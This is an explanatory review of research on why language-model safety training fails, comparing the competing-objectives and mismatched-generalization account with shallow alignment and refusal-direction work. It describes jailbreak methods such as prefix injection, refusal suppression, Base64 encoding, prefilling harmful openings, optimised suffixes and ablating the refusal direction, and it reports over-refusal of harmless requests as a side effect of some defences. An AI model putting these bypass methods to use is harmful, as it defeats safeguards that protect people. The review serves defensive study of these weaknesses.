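# Rival Explanations of Why AI Safety Training Fails

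## The two-way account and how to test a rival

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests. It works on most plain requests but fails on many disguised ones. A user who rewords a forbidden question, or wraps it in other instructions, can sometimes get an answthat the plain question would not. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation: these failures occur either because the model's objectives conflict or because its abilities extend to inputs that its safety training never covered.

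Later explanations focus on the first few words of an answer, a gap inside the model between recognising harm and refusing, the "Assistant" character that training teaches a model to play, or chance early in training. Some of these may be the 2023 account in other words, while others may describe the same failures from inside the model or failures that the account leaves out. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions and some tools for looking inside a model.

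### From base model to aligned model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Pretraining teaches the model to assign these probabilities, using an enormous and varied body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces the *base model*. A base model continues text and has no settled habit of helping or refusing. Given a question about picking locks, it may produce an answer, a list of similar questions or a forum argument, depending on what usually follows such a question in writing.

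Post-training turns the base model into an *aligned model*, which assists with some requests and refuses others. Developers typically fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Many add adversarial training, in which they write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that human ratings can be inconsistent, biased or incomplete, that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for every real use, and that attackers routinely devise attacks that the last round of adversarial training did not include.

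A *refusal* is a reply that declines the harmful content of a request, even if it answers a harmless part. A *jailbreak* is a reworded or wrapped request that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model replies to the modified prompt with harmful material that answers the original request. A reply that explains how to make a bath bomb, when the original request was about a bomb, neither refuses nor complies, so they label it "unclear". *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the output changes with the surface form of the request even though the intent stays the same.

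### What attack success rate measures

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. It looks like a simple percentage, and comparisons between papers lean on it heavily, so its quirks matter. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that it is usually a fraction of requests and not of replies. If an attacker may try each request up to K times, one success is enough. For independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

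1 − (1 − p)^K

so an attack that works one time in a hundred reaches about 60% when the attacker gets 90 tries, without having become any better.

How replies are judged matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One attack translated the requests into languages with little presence in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a second language model graded whether the replies were specific and convincing answers. Of one model's 50 replies, 31 only translated the request back into English. This matters for the 2023 account because translation is a standard example of abilities extending beyond safety training. The models mostly could not follow the translated requests, so there was little ability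 here for safety training to have failed to cover.

Tests that measure the rate of unsafe replies under attack also need to measure the rate without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) put the same harmful requests to eight open-weight systems with and without jailbreaks. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, so the rate without jailbreaks was more than half the rate with them. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. Claude v1.3 did this in 2023, when it refused a harmless control question once the question was framed as role-play.

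### The two failure modes

Developers train one network to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. Wei and colleagues use the term *competing objectives* for failures in which the training to follow instructions or predict text plausibly outweighs the training to refuse. An attacker causes such a failure with a prompt that the model can answer only with forbidden content or with a reply that its training in prediction and instruction-following has made very unlikely.

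Their mild example is a request for tools to cut down a stop sign, which GPT-4 refused when they asked directly. In the attack they call prefix injection, the user also tells the model to open its reply with an eager, innocuous-looking phrase. They reason that the model complies because this is a harmless instruction, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. The reply now begins with enthusiastic agreement. In the text the model learned from, a refusal rarely follows such agreement, so the most likely continuation is the answer. A related attack, refusal suppression, forbids the stock phrases of a refusal, which makes the tokens that normally start one less likely. Once the model has started to answer, its tendency to continue text plausibly leads it to finish.

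Part of this conflict is visible in the training formula. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which Wei and colleagues say GPT-4 was based, learned from an objective with roughly this shape:

(reward from human ratings) − β × (distance from the base model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the base model, and β and γ are weights. Training therefore penalizes the model for moving away from its pretrained behavior even while it rewards refusals. Wei and colleagues infer that a larger model or more data would not remove the conflict, since the training objective is its likely cause.

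*Mismatched generalization* happens when a model's abilities extend to an input that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model learns many skills that no safety example covers. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign request in plain English but answered it in Base64, a common encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Wei and colleagues suppose that large models learn to read Base64 and follow instructions written in it during pretraining, while safety training contains no inputs this unnatural. The model answers the request as it would any other, because nothing has taught it to refuse requests in that form.

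Based on this half of the account, Wei and colleagues expected each new ability that came with scale to open more gaps in safety training unless that training grew to match. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoding, and 91% of its replies to the attack counted as unclear. GPT-4 could read it and gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests. The weaker model was safer here only because it did not understand the question. As a remedy, Wei and colleagues proposed "safety-capability parity", which means safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

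Researchers still use the pair to sort attacks, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). But some later taxonomies, such as *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), add categories.

### The evidence of 2023

In the spring of 2023, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 curated requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had treated as harmful in testing, and labelled every reply by hand. On every model, at least one attack worked for each request. They then ran the three strongest attacks against GPT-4 and Claude on 317 more requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

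Those totals show that the models were vulnerable, but they are little evidence of why, since any large enough collection of tricks might have worked as well. The evidence for the causes comes from the ablations, which are variants of an attack that leave out or reverse one ingredient. The counts below are the results for the curated set, converted from percentages.

| Harmful answers, out of 32 requests | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
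|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0 |
| Eager opening phrase | 7 | 0 |
| Opening changed to "Hello!" | 2 | 0 |
| Rules against refusal phrases | 8 | 5 |
| The same rules inverted | 0 | 0 |
| Encoded request and encoded answer | 11 | 12 |
| Encoded request with instructions, plain answer | 3 | 0 |
| Encoded request, no other text | 5 | 1 |
| Plain request, encoded answer | 2 | 1 |

On GPT-4, changing the opening words removed most of the effect, and inverting the rules removed all of it. This fits the competing-objectives explanation well, because the request and the general shape of the prompt stayed the same and only the pressure against refusing changed. The opening-phrase comparison can't test the explanation on Claude, which never complied with either version. The counts are small throughout.

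The encoding results fit the two-way account less neatly. Encoding the request did some of the damage, but the full attack also needed an encoded answer. If the attack worked only because safety training did not cover encoded input, the encoded request should have done most of the damage alone. Wei and colleagues explain this by noting that the part of the answer already written influences whether the model refuses, which prefix injection also exploits. So their standard example of mismatched generalization seems to owe some of its strength to how the answer begins, which later work on shallow safety alignment made central. Their most effective single method, which drew harmful answers from GPT-4 to 94% of the curated requests, combined ideas from both failure modes, so its success cannot be credited to either one alone.

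A larger limit is that Wei and colleagues could observe only prompts and replies, because neither company had published its model's parameters or training data. They describe themselves as "limited to indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses and ask for work on open models.

The defences have changed since. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times more expert effort on one model than on another released six months earlier. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one by its method above $14,000. For two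 other leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, the same method cost less than $300 each. Products like these add input and output filters and monitors around the model, so their resistance does not show that refusal training itself is now sound. Smaller open models are better evidence of why refusal training fails, because researchers can retrain them and examine their internals.

### Causes in training and breaks inside the model

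Wei and colleagues place both failure modes "at the level of data and training". They give a *training-level explanation*, an account of what in the data or objectives produced a weakness. A *mechanism-level explanation* is an account of which step inside the model fails when the weakness appears.

The encoded stop-sign request shows how one gap in training can lead to different failures inside the model. Suppose that the training-level explanation is right and safety training contained no encoded requests. At least two things could go wrong inside the model. It might decode the request well enough to answer it but never represent it internally as harmful. Or it might form that representation, but the step that normally leads from there to a refusal might not follow. In either case, an outside observer would see only that the model answered. A missing refusal step might also have different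 causes in training, such as a gap in the data in one model and a conflict of objectives in another. Finding the step that failed therefore does not refute a training-level explanation, and knowing about the gap in the data is not enough to identify that step.

### Three possible verdicts

A rival explanation may *reduce* to one of the two failure modes. It then uses new terms for a conflict of objectives or a gap in coverage, and it predicts no failure that the older account would not. Developers can test for this by adding the missing kind of input to safety training or weakening the competing objective. If the weakness that the rival describes then disappears completely, the rival is not a separate explanation. If the rival predicts more accurately than the two-way account which attacks will work, including attacks that nobody used to devise it, that would be evidence that it does not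 reduce.

The rival explanation may instead describe *a different level of the same failure*, in which a particular step inside the model breaks because conflict or missing coverage made it fragile. Showing this takes two kinds of evidence. Researchers must change the step directly, with the prompt held fixed, and show that refusal appears or disappears as a result. They must also link the step to training, ideally by comparing copies of a model that differ only in what their safety training contained. With only the first kind of evidence, they would not know how the mechanism arose.

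The rival may instead explain failures that involve neither conflicting objectives nor inputs that safety training didn't cover. A persuasive case would be a model that fails on requests much like those in its safety data, with no added instruction that conflicts with its safety training. Another would be two models trained on the same data with the same objectives that are vulnerable to different attacks. The two-way account could not explain this difference, because it attributes weaknesses to data and objectives.

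A defender of the two-way account can make this last verdict impossible by definition. Every answer to a harmful request also follows an instruction, so the defender can always say that instruction-following outweighed safety training. The defender can also say that safety training didn't cover an input simply because the model failed on it. Used this way, the account fits any result and so predicts nothing. It is testable only where someone can establish the conflict or the gap separately from the failure, either by varying the pull while the request stays the same, as the 2023 ablations did, or by inspecting the safety data.

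A result from Nguyen and colleagues shows how hard it is to find a clear failure outside the two-way account. They gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 50 harmful requests in their original wording and randomly sampled 100 replies to each. For half of the requests, the grading model scored at least one reply as a success. This looks like a failure outside the account, because no wrapper supplied a competing pull and safety training should cover blunt requests best. But some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and picking the best of 100 amplifies any grading mistakes. The bare request also exerts some pull towards compliance, which might occasionally be enough to produce a harmful reply. The result does establish that refusal is probabilistic and that one observed refusal is weak evidence of safety.

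### Reading and changing activations

Claims about mechanisms rely on a few techniques. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. Most of the relevant work reads activations from the residual stream, the running representation that each layer adds to and passes on. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, usually thousands. A *direction* is a vector in that space along which activations lie further when a concept such as harm or refusal is present.

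The usual way to find one is to subtract averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just before the reply. With μ for the mean over the harmful instructions and ν for the mean over the harmless ones, the direction is

r = μ − ν

In a toy model with two numbers per activation, harmful requests might average (4, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (3, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. Scaling r to length one gives the direction r̂ = (1, 0).

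*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. The parameters stay the same. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the remaining layers process the shifted state. In the toy model, adding r to a harmless request at (1, 3) moves it to (4, 3), so its first number matches the harmful average.

*Projection removal*, which Arditi and colleagues call directional ablation, deletes the part of an activation x that lies along the direction:

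x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The dot product x · r̂ measures how far x extends along r̂. For x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Removing this direction means subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from x, which leaves (0, 4). If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the dot product is 5 and removal erases the whole activation, leaving (0, 0). Removing (1, 0) does not make a harmful request's activation typical of harmless ones, because it sets the first number to 0, and that number averages 1 for harmless requests in the toy model.

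Arditi and colleagues applied both operations to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Wei and colleagues lacked this kind of direct access.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, removing a component can suggest that it is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering can suggest that it is sufficient in that context. Another component might take over on other inputs, and an added vector may bypass the computation that normally produces the state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not, on its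 own, as an explanation of the mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls what steering finds a "control handle". To show that the model itself uses the direction as a variable, researchers would also want the direction's effect to carry over to new kinds of input and to be limited to one specific thing.

The method of averages is also ambiguous. Aligned models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two groups of requests differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model is about to refuse. The difference between their means could reflect either or both. Refusal may have more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different types of refusal, but these directions share a substantial component. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of 11 refusal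 categories suppressed refusal broadly across all of them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the number of directions needed to control refusal as unsettled.

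## Safety concentrated in the first output tokens

In the 2023 experiments, how a reply began strongly affected how it continued. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because safety training changes a model mainly at the first few tokens of its answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest follows because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. If something gets the model past those tokens without a refusal, it continues much as the base model would. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

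### Comparing two models token by token

The claim is about where in an answer the aligned model differs from its base model, so testing it takes a measure of difference at each position. Qi and colleagues use the *per-token KL divergence*. Both models read the same request and the same partial answer. With p(v) for the probability that the aligned model gives to v as the next token and q(v) for the base model's, the divergence at that position is

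D = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the models agree exactly, and it grows as the aligned model favours tokens that the base model considered unlikely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

To see the scale, sort all possible first tokens into those that open a refusal and those that don't. Suppose the aligned model opens with a refusal with probability 0.96 and the base model with 0.05. Then

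0.96 ln(0.96/0.05) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.95) ≈ 2.84 − 0.13 = 2.71 nats

At some later position, suppose the aligned model gives a certain kind of continuation a probability of 0.55 and the base model gives it 0.50. Then

0.55 ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.052 − 0.047 = 0.005 nats

The opening differs more than 500 times as much. Combining tokens into two groups cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence over the full vocabulary would be at least 2.71 nats in the first case.

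Qi and colleagues paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran these texts through the base and aligned versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. In both models, the divergence between the two versions was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Because the answers were harmful, a low divergence at the thirtieth token means that, after 29 tokens of harmful material, the aligned version is about as likely to continue as the base version. A low divergence late in an ordinary refusal would not be a concern.

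### What the opening words decide

The aligned Llama-2 model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 instructions, and the aligned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. To find out how much these few words contribute to safety, Qi and colleagues began the base models' answers with a refusal, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 grade the results.

The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when its response had no refusal opening, and to between 2.1% and 16.4% when it had one, depending on the wording. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. With "I apologize" alone, the rate was about 14% in both models. With "I apologize, but I cannot", it was 2.1% for Llama-2 and 1.0% for Gemma, because "I cannot" is rarely followed by a set of instructions, while almost anything can follow an apology. The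 models had evidently learned during pretraining how to finish a refusal, so safety training could get most of the desired behaviour just by making them start one.

This shows that a shortcut exists, but the developers' training might have done more than take it. The reverse experiment is better evidence. Qi and colleagues started an aligned model's answer with the first tokens of a harmful one, then let the model continue. Researchers call this prefilling, and *forced opening* is a plainer name for it. The software supplies the words in a forced opening, whereas in the prefix injection of 2023 the user asks for an eager phrase and the model may decline to write it. Anyone who runs an open model can force an opening, and some commercial interfaces have allowed it too.

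When their answers were forced to begin with harmful text, the aligned models went from almost no harmful answers to more than 50%. The aligned Llama-2 model reached 42.1% after five harmful tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty, so most of the increase came from the first five. Even after forty tokens, the model did not give a harmful answer in 43% of cases. Qi and colleagues say that safety alignment "primarily" affects the first few tokens, and "only" would overstate their finding.

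Qi and colleagues extend the account to attacks that don't directly alter the model's answer. Some attackers run an automatic search for a string of text that, added to the request, makes an affirmative opening likely. The search targets only the opening, but the rest of the harmful answer tends to follow. An even simpler attack is to sample repeatedly. If a model opens with a refusal 96% of the time, one try in 25 starts some other way, and a shallowly aligned model has little to steer it back to refusing. This might be part of the reason why Nguyen and colleagues got some apparently harmful replies from Llama 2 just by repeating plain requests. Qi and colleagues also report that harmful fine-tuning changes the first few tokens most.

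### Why training stops at the opening

The probability that a language model writes a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, finishes it with probability 0.8. It then writes the whole answer with probability 0.4. Training that cuts the first probability to 0.001 cuts the product to 0.0008, so the model will appear safe in any test of its ordinary behaviour, although it still finishes a harmful answer with probability 0.8 once it has started one.

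The usual training methods do not reduce that second factor. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people do not write answers that give the first step of a harmful procedure and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself. Once it refuses at the first token nearly every time, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so training rarely scores what it does next. In the example above, the model would produce one such start in about a thousand samples.

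The penalty for moving away from the base model has almost no effect on how the model would continue a harmful answer, because developers also compute it on the model's own answers. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, list this penalty among the causes of shallow alignment because it favors small changes. That may be why training leaves the later part of a refusal close to what the base model would write, but it is a weaker explanation for why harmful continuations remain unchanged. They also point out that refusal openings earn a high reward whatever the request, so a model can learn one opening and use it everywhere.

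A third common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), doesn't fit this explanation as well. It trains on pairs of complete answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. If the worse answer is a full harmful reply, the training data include the later part of harmful text. But models may still learn mostly about openings from these data. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut the answers in preference datasets short at various points and trained models on what was left. They found that the signal separating preferred answers from rejected ones is often in the early tokens.

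*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the problem to sequential training. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so parameters that affect them receive contributions from many terms of the training objective, whichever alignment method the developer uses. This argument applies equally to training a model to write in French or use bullet points, so on its own it doesn't explain why safety in particular should stay at the front of the answer.

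### A theorem about predictable text

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a proof that covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. By *autoregressive consistency* they mean the tendency of a next-token predictor to continue a text in the direction it has taken. They make the strong assumption that, for every request and answer in the safety data and any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. In other words, a few tokens into an answer, the base model predicts each remaining token with near certainty, whether the answer is a refusal or a harmful reply. The assumption matters only if that position comes well before the answer ends.

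The proof starts from the last step of the model's computation. The model gives every token a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model is already nearly certain, changing the scores a little hardly changes the probabilities. With just two tokens, the probability p of one of them changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as its score rises. That is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For a full vocabulary, the rates form a matrix A. With p now standing for the probability of the actual next token, the size of this matrix obeys

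‖A‖² ≤ 1 − p² < 2ε

Training changes the probabilities indirectly, by adjusting the parameters that produce the scores. Lyu and colleagues assume that the scores' sensitivity to the parameters never exceeds a constant C. The sensitivity of the late probabilities is then at most C√(2ε), which is small when ε is small. Both training methods build their objective from the log-probabilities of individual tokens, so the early tokens contribute most of the gradient, the vector that determines how each update moves the parameters, and the late tokens contribute little.

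One update therefore barely changes the late probabilities. The model is still nearly certain about the late tokens, with a slightly larger ε, so the same reasoning applies to the next update. Lyu and colleagues repeat this argument for any fixed number of updates to bound the total drift. They also assume that the gradient and certain second derivatives stay bounded, and that the steps are small enough for the number of updates. Under these assumptions, the aligned model ends up close to the base model at every late position.

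The theorem assumes that training succeeds at the early positions and proves only that the later ones stay unchanged. A more serious problem is its assumption that the model is nearly certain of the next token at those later positions. Lyu and colleagues tested this on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5. They regard this as support for a weaker version of the assumption, because ordinary language offers many ways to continue the same thought.

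That reading is reasonable, but it loses the guarantee, because at ε = 0.5 the bound √(2ε) equals 1, and the matrix A is always smaller than that. An average near 0.5 probably also mixes tokens the model could predict almost perfectly with others it could not, and the latter would still give a sizeable training signal late in the answer. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that training on a token tends to change the model less the more predictable the token already is.

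Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, by proving that the training signal concentrates at the positions where an answer's harmfulness is decided and vanishes after them. On this view, the signal isn't tied to a particular number of tokens, so if an answer stayed harmless for two paragraphs before it turned harmful, the signal should reach that far.

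Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's tendency to continue text. If they are right, the start of the answer should not be the only weak point. To test this, they inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model continue. The aligned Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models continued harmfully more than 75% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with the depth explanation, because the model had already written the refusal opening that supposedly makes it safe. Safety training acts on the first few tokens, but what the model does next seems to depend heavily on the text it has just read.

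### Training models to turn back

If safety training never shows a model recovering from a harmful beginning, developers can add examples that do. Qi and colleagues built *recovery examples*, each containing a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then a refusal. People wouldn't normally write an answer that breaks off mid-procedure to refuse. The researchers fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2 model on 256 of these examples. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and half the time it followed between 1 and 100 harmful tokens. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers to keep its other behaviour stable.

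| Attack on the aligned Llama-2 model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, a second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, a third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

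The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens of harmful answers, as the account predicts. The model's quality on ordinary instructions hardly changed, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Forced openings lost nearly all their effect, while optimised suffixes kept much of theirs.

The table has no control for the extra safety training itself, and another 256 refusals of any kind might have helped. Lyu and colleagues made that comparison by training copies of the same Llama-2 model on the same safety data but varying the text before the refusal. The percentages below show how often the models gave harmful answers after 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text.

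| What the added training contained | Harmful text at the start (25 / 100 tokens) | Harmful text inside a refusal (25 / 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful passage in mid-refusal | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

Training on more plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable. Training on recovery examples removed most of that vulnerability and worked best against the kind of harmful text the examples contained. The two recovery methods were compared slightly unevenly, because for the mid-refusal copy Lyu and colleagues tried 32 positions per example and trained on the one where the model was most inclined to continue harmfully. The comparison with plain refusals is fair enough, though, and is the best available evidence that omissions in safety training cause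 this weakness.

Recovery training protects less as the harmful opening gets longer. The recovery examples in this comparison contained 50 harmful tokens, and the failure rate for harmful starts climbed steadily from 3.8% at 25 tokens to 20.9% at 100. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) forced openings of up to thousands of tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma-2 model with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The same model without it refused at most 1.3% of the time. They conclude that recovery training only moves the failure point later in the response. They counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that switched to harmless text without such a phrase would have counted as failing.

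### Defences that use the early decision

A defender can also make use of how much depends on the start of an answer. Zhang and colleagues do this without changing the model's parameters. Chat software marks the start of the assistant's turn with a few special tokens. Their method pauses the answer at intervals, inserts this marker again and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If this new text contains a refusal, the software stops the original answer. After 500 harmful tokens, the method raised Gemma-2's refusal rate from almost zero to between 79% and 94%, well above what recovery training achieved.

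The harmful text was still in the model's context, and only the cue for a new turn had changed. The model could still refuse, but it did so mainly at the start of a turn, where training had taught it to. The text's harmfulness could also be detected from the model's activations throughout.

Gu and colleagues control only the first token of a model's answers. They collect refusals from the model, record how often each first token occurs, and make the model start every answer with a token drawn from that distribution. For most models, this token is "I". On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, the success rate of attacks using optimised suffixes dropped from 98% to 0%. The method had little effect on answers to harmless requests, although the Gemma-2 model refused 20.8% of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions, up from 12.0%, and some coding scores fell by several points.

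The token "I" is not itself a refusal, since "I can help with that" also starts with it. Fixing it as the first token makes refusal more likely only if the request also looks harmful to the model; otherwise the model would refuse every request. The request therefore still has some influence after the first token, so a strict version of shallow alignment, in which the opening alone determines whether the model refuses, cannot be right.

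In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the model choose explicitly how to respond, rather than implicitly through its opening words. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. They train it with reinforcement learning on a mix of harmless conversations and ones that spread a harmful request over several turns. In one version of the method, the reward depends only on whether the final label is correct and a reply follows it.

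Across five sets of such conversations, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies 59.9% of the time on average. Instructions to use the new format raised this to 66.3%, and training raised it to 90.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. These gains came with a large increase in refusals of harmless requests. On a standard test of such refusals, Llama's rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%. On a harder test, both models' final rates were above 54%.

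Ma and colleagues also tested whether the label controls the reply by overwriting it in 104 held-out conversations. When they forced "refuse", even the untrained models gave only safe replies, much as opening with a refusal had made the base models safer in 2024. When they forced "comply", the untrained models became unsafe, but the trained ones stayed much safer, so training had changed the reply as well as the label. They also kept the "refuse" label but forced the first tokens of a harmful reply after it. A handful of tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. Trained Llama withstood more forced tokens, while trained Qwen did only slightly better than its untrained version. An explicit decision moves the critical position and helps a lot against users who can write only their own side of the conversation, but it does not remove the model's tendency to continue the text already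 there.

In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) adjust all the tokens of an answer together while the model runs, instead of having it write them in order. They argue that a harmful start then no longer commits the model to a harmful answer.

### Newer models, and models that reason first

Most of these measurements come from models with seven to nine billion parameters, some of which date from 2023, but the basic weakness also appears in newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that 25 harmful tokens cut refusals from almost 100% to below 10% on one standard set of requests in several models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as strongly aligned in depth, fell below 25% after 100 tokens. When they inserted the turn marker again, the rate recovered to more than 95%, even after 500 tokens.

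Gu and colleagues found that all the refusals they collected from newer models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) began with "I". They take this as a sign that advanced models rely on a shallow shortcut. This is weak evidence, because a model that could recover from any harmful beginning might also start its refusals with "I". Telling the two kinds of model apart would require forcing the model's opening words or comparing it with its base model.

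Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, obtained harmful material from all 50 open-weight models they tested. Some reasoning models were more resistant, as might be expected of models that can consider a request before replying, but several wrote the material in their reasoning and then often refused in the final answer. This resembles the effect of the turn marker. When the model reaches a point that looks like the start of an answer, it starts refusing again, even though the harmful text is already written.

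Safety training designed for reasoning models may reach beyond the first output tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to use its own reasoning for safety. It reports that on safety data, the model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer, unlike in the 2024 curve. On general data, the divergence stays low. The high divergence means that training changed the later tokens, but only a test that forces the model to begin a harmful answer can show whether it would then stop.

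### Does the account reduce to the earlier one?

The two-way account already covers forced openings as a case of competing objectives. A forced opening lacks the instruction to begin eagerly that the user gives in prefix injection, so mostly the model's tendency to continue text plausibly competes with its safety training.

Qi and colleagues' causal explanation seems closer to mismatched generalization. A language model predicts each token from its own earlier words as well as the user's, so a half-written harmful answer becomes part of its input. Pretraining taught the model to continue almost any text, including such an answer, but safety training contained no examples of one. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes the same view of safety training in general, arguing that such training only makes existing patterns of refusal more probable and is unlikely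 to extend to attacks outside the training data.

The two readings are compatible. Continuation outweighs refusal at the moment of failure because training never strengthened refusal at that point. A single failure fits both categories of the two-way account easily, which is a slight problem for the account, but its proposers never claimed that the categories exclude each other.

The obvious way to test whether mismatched generalization explains shallow alignment is to add the missing inputs to safety training. The copies that Lyu and colleagues trained come close to an ideal version of this test. Recovery examples removed most of the weakness. The remaining weakness grew as the harmful text became longer than in the examples or appeared in a different place, as expected if the cause is a gap in training coverage. On this evidence, most of shallow alignment is mismatched generalization, provided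 that "input" includes the answer so far.

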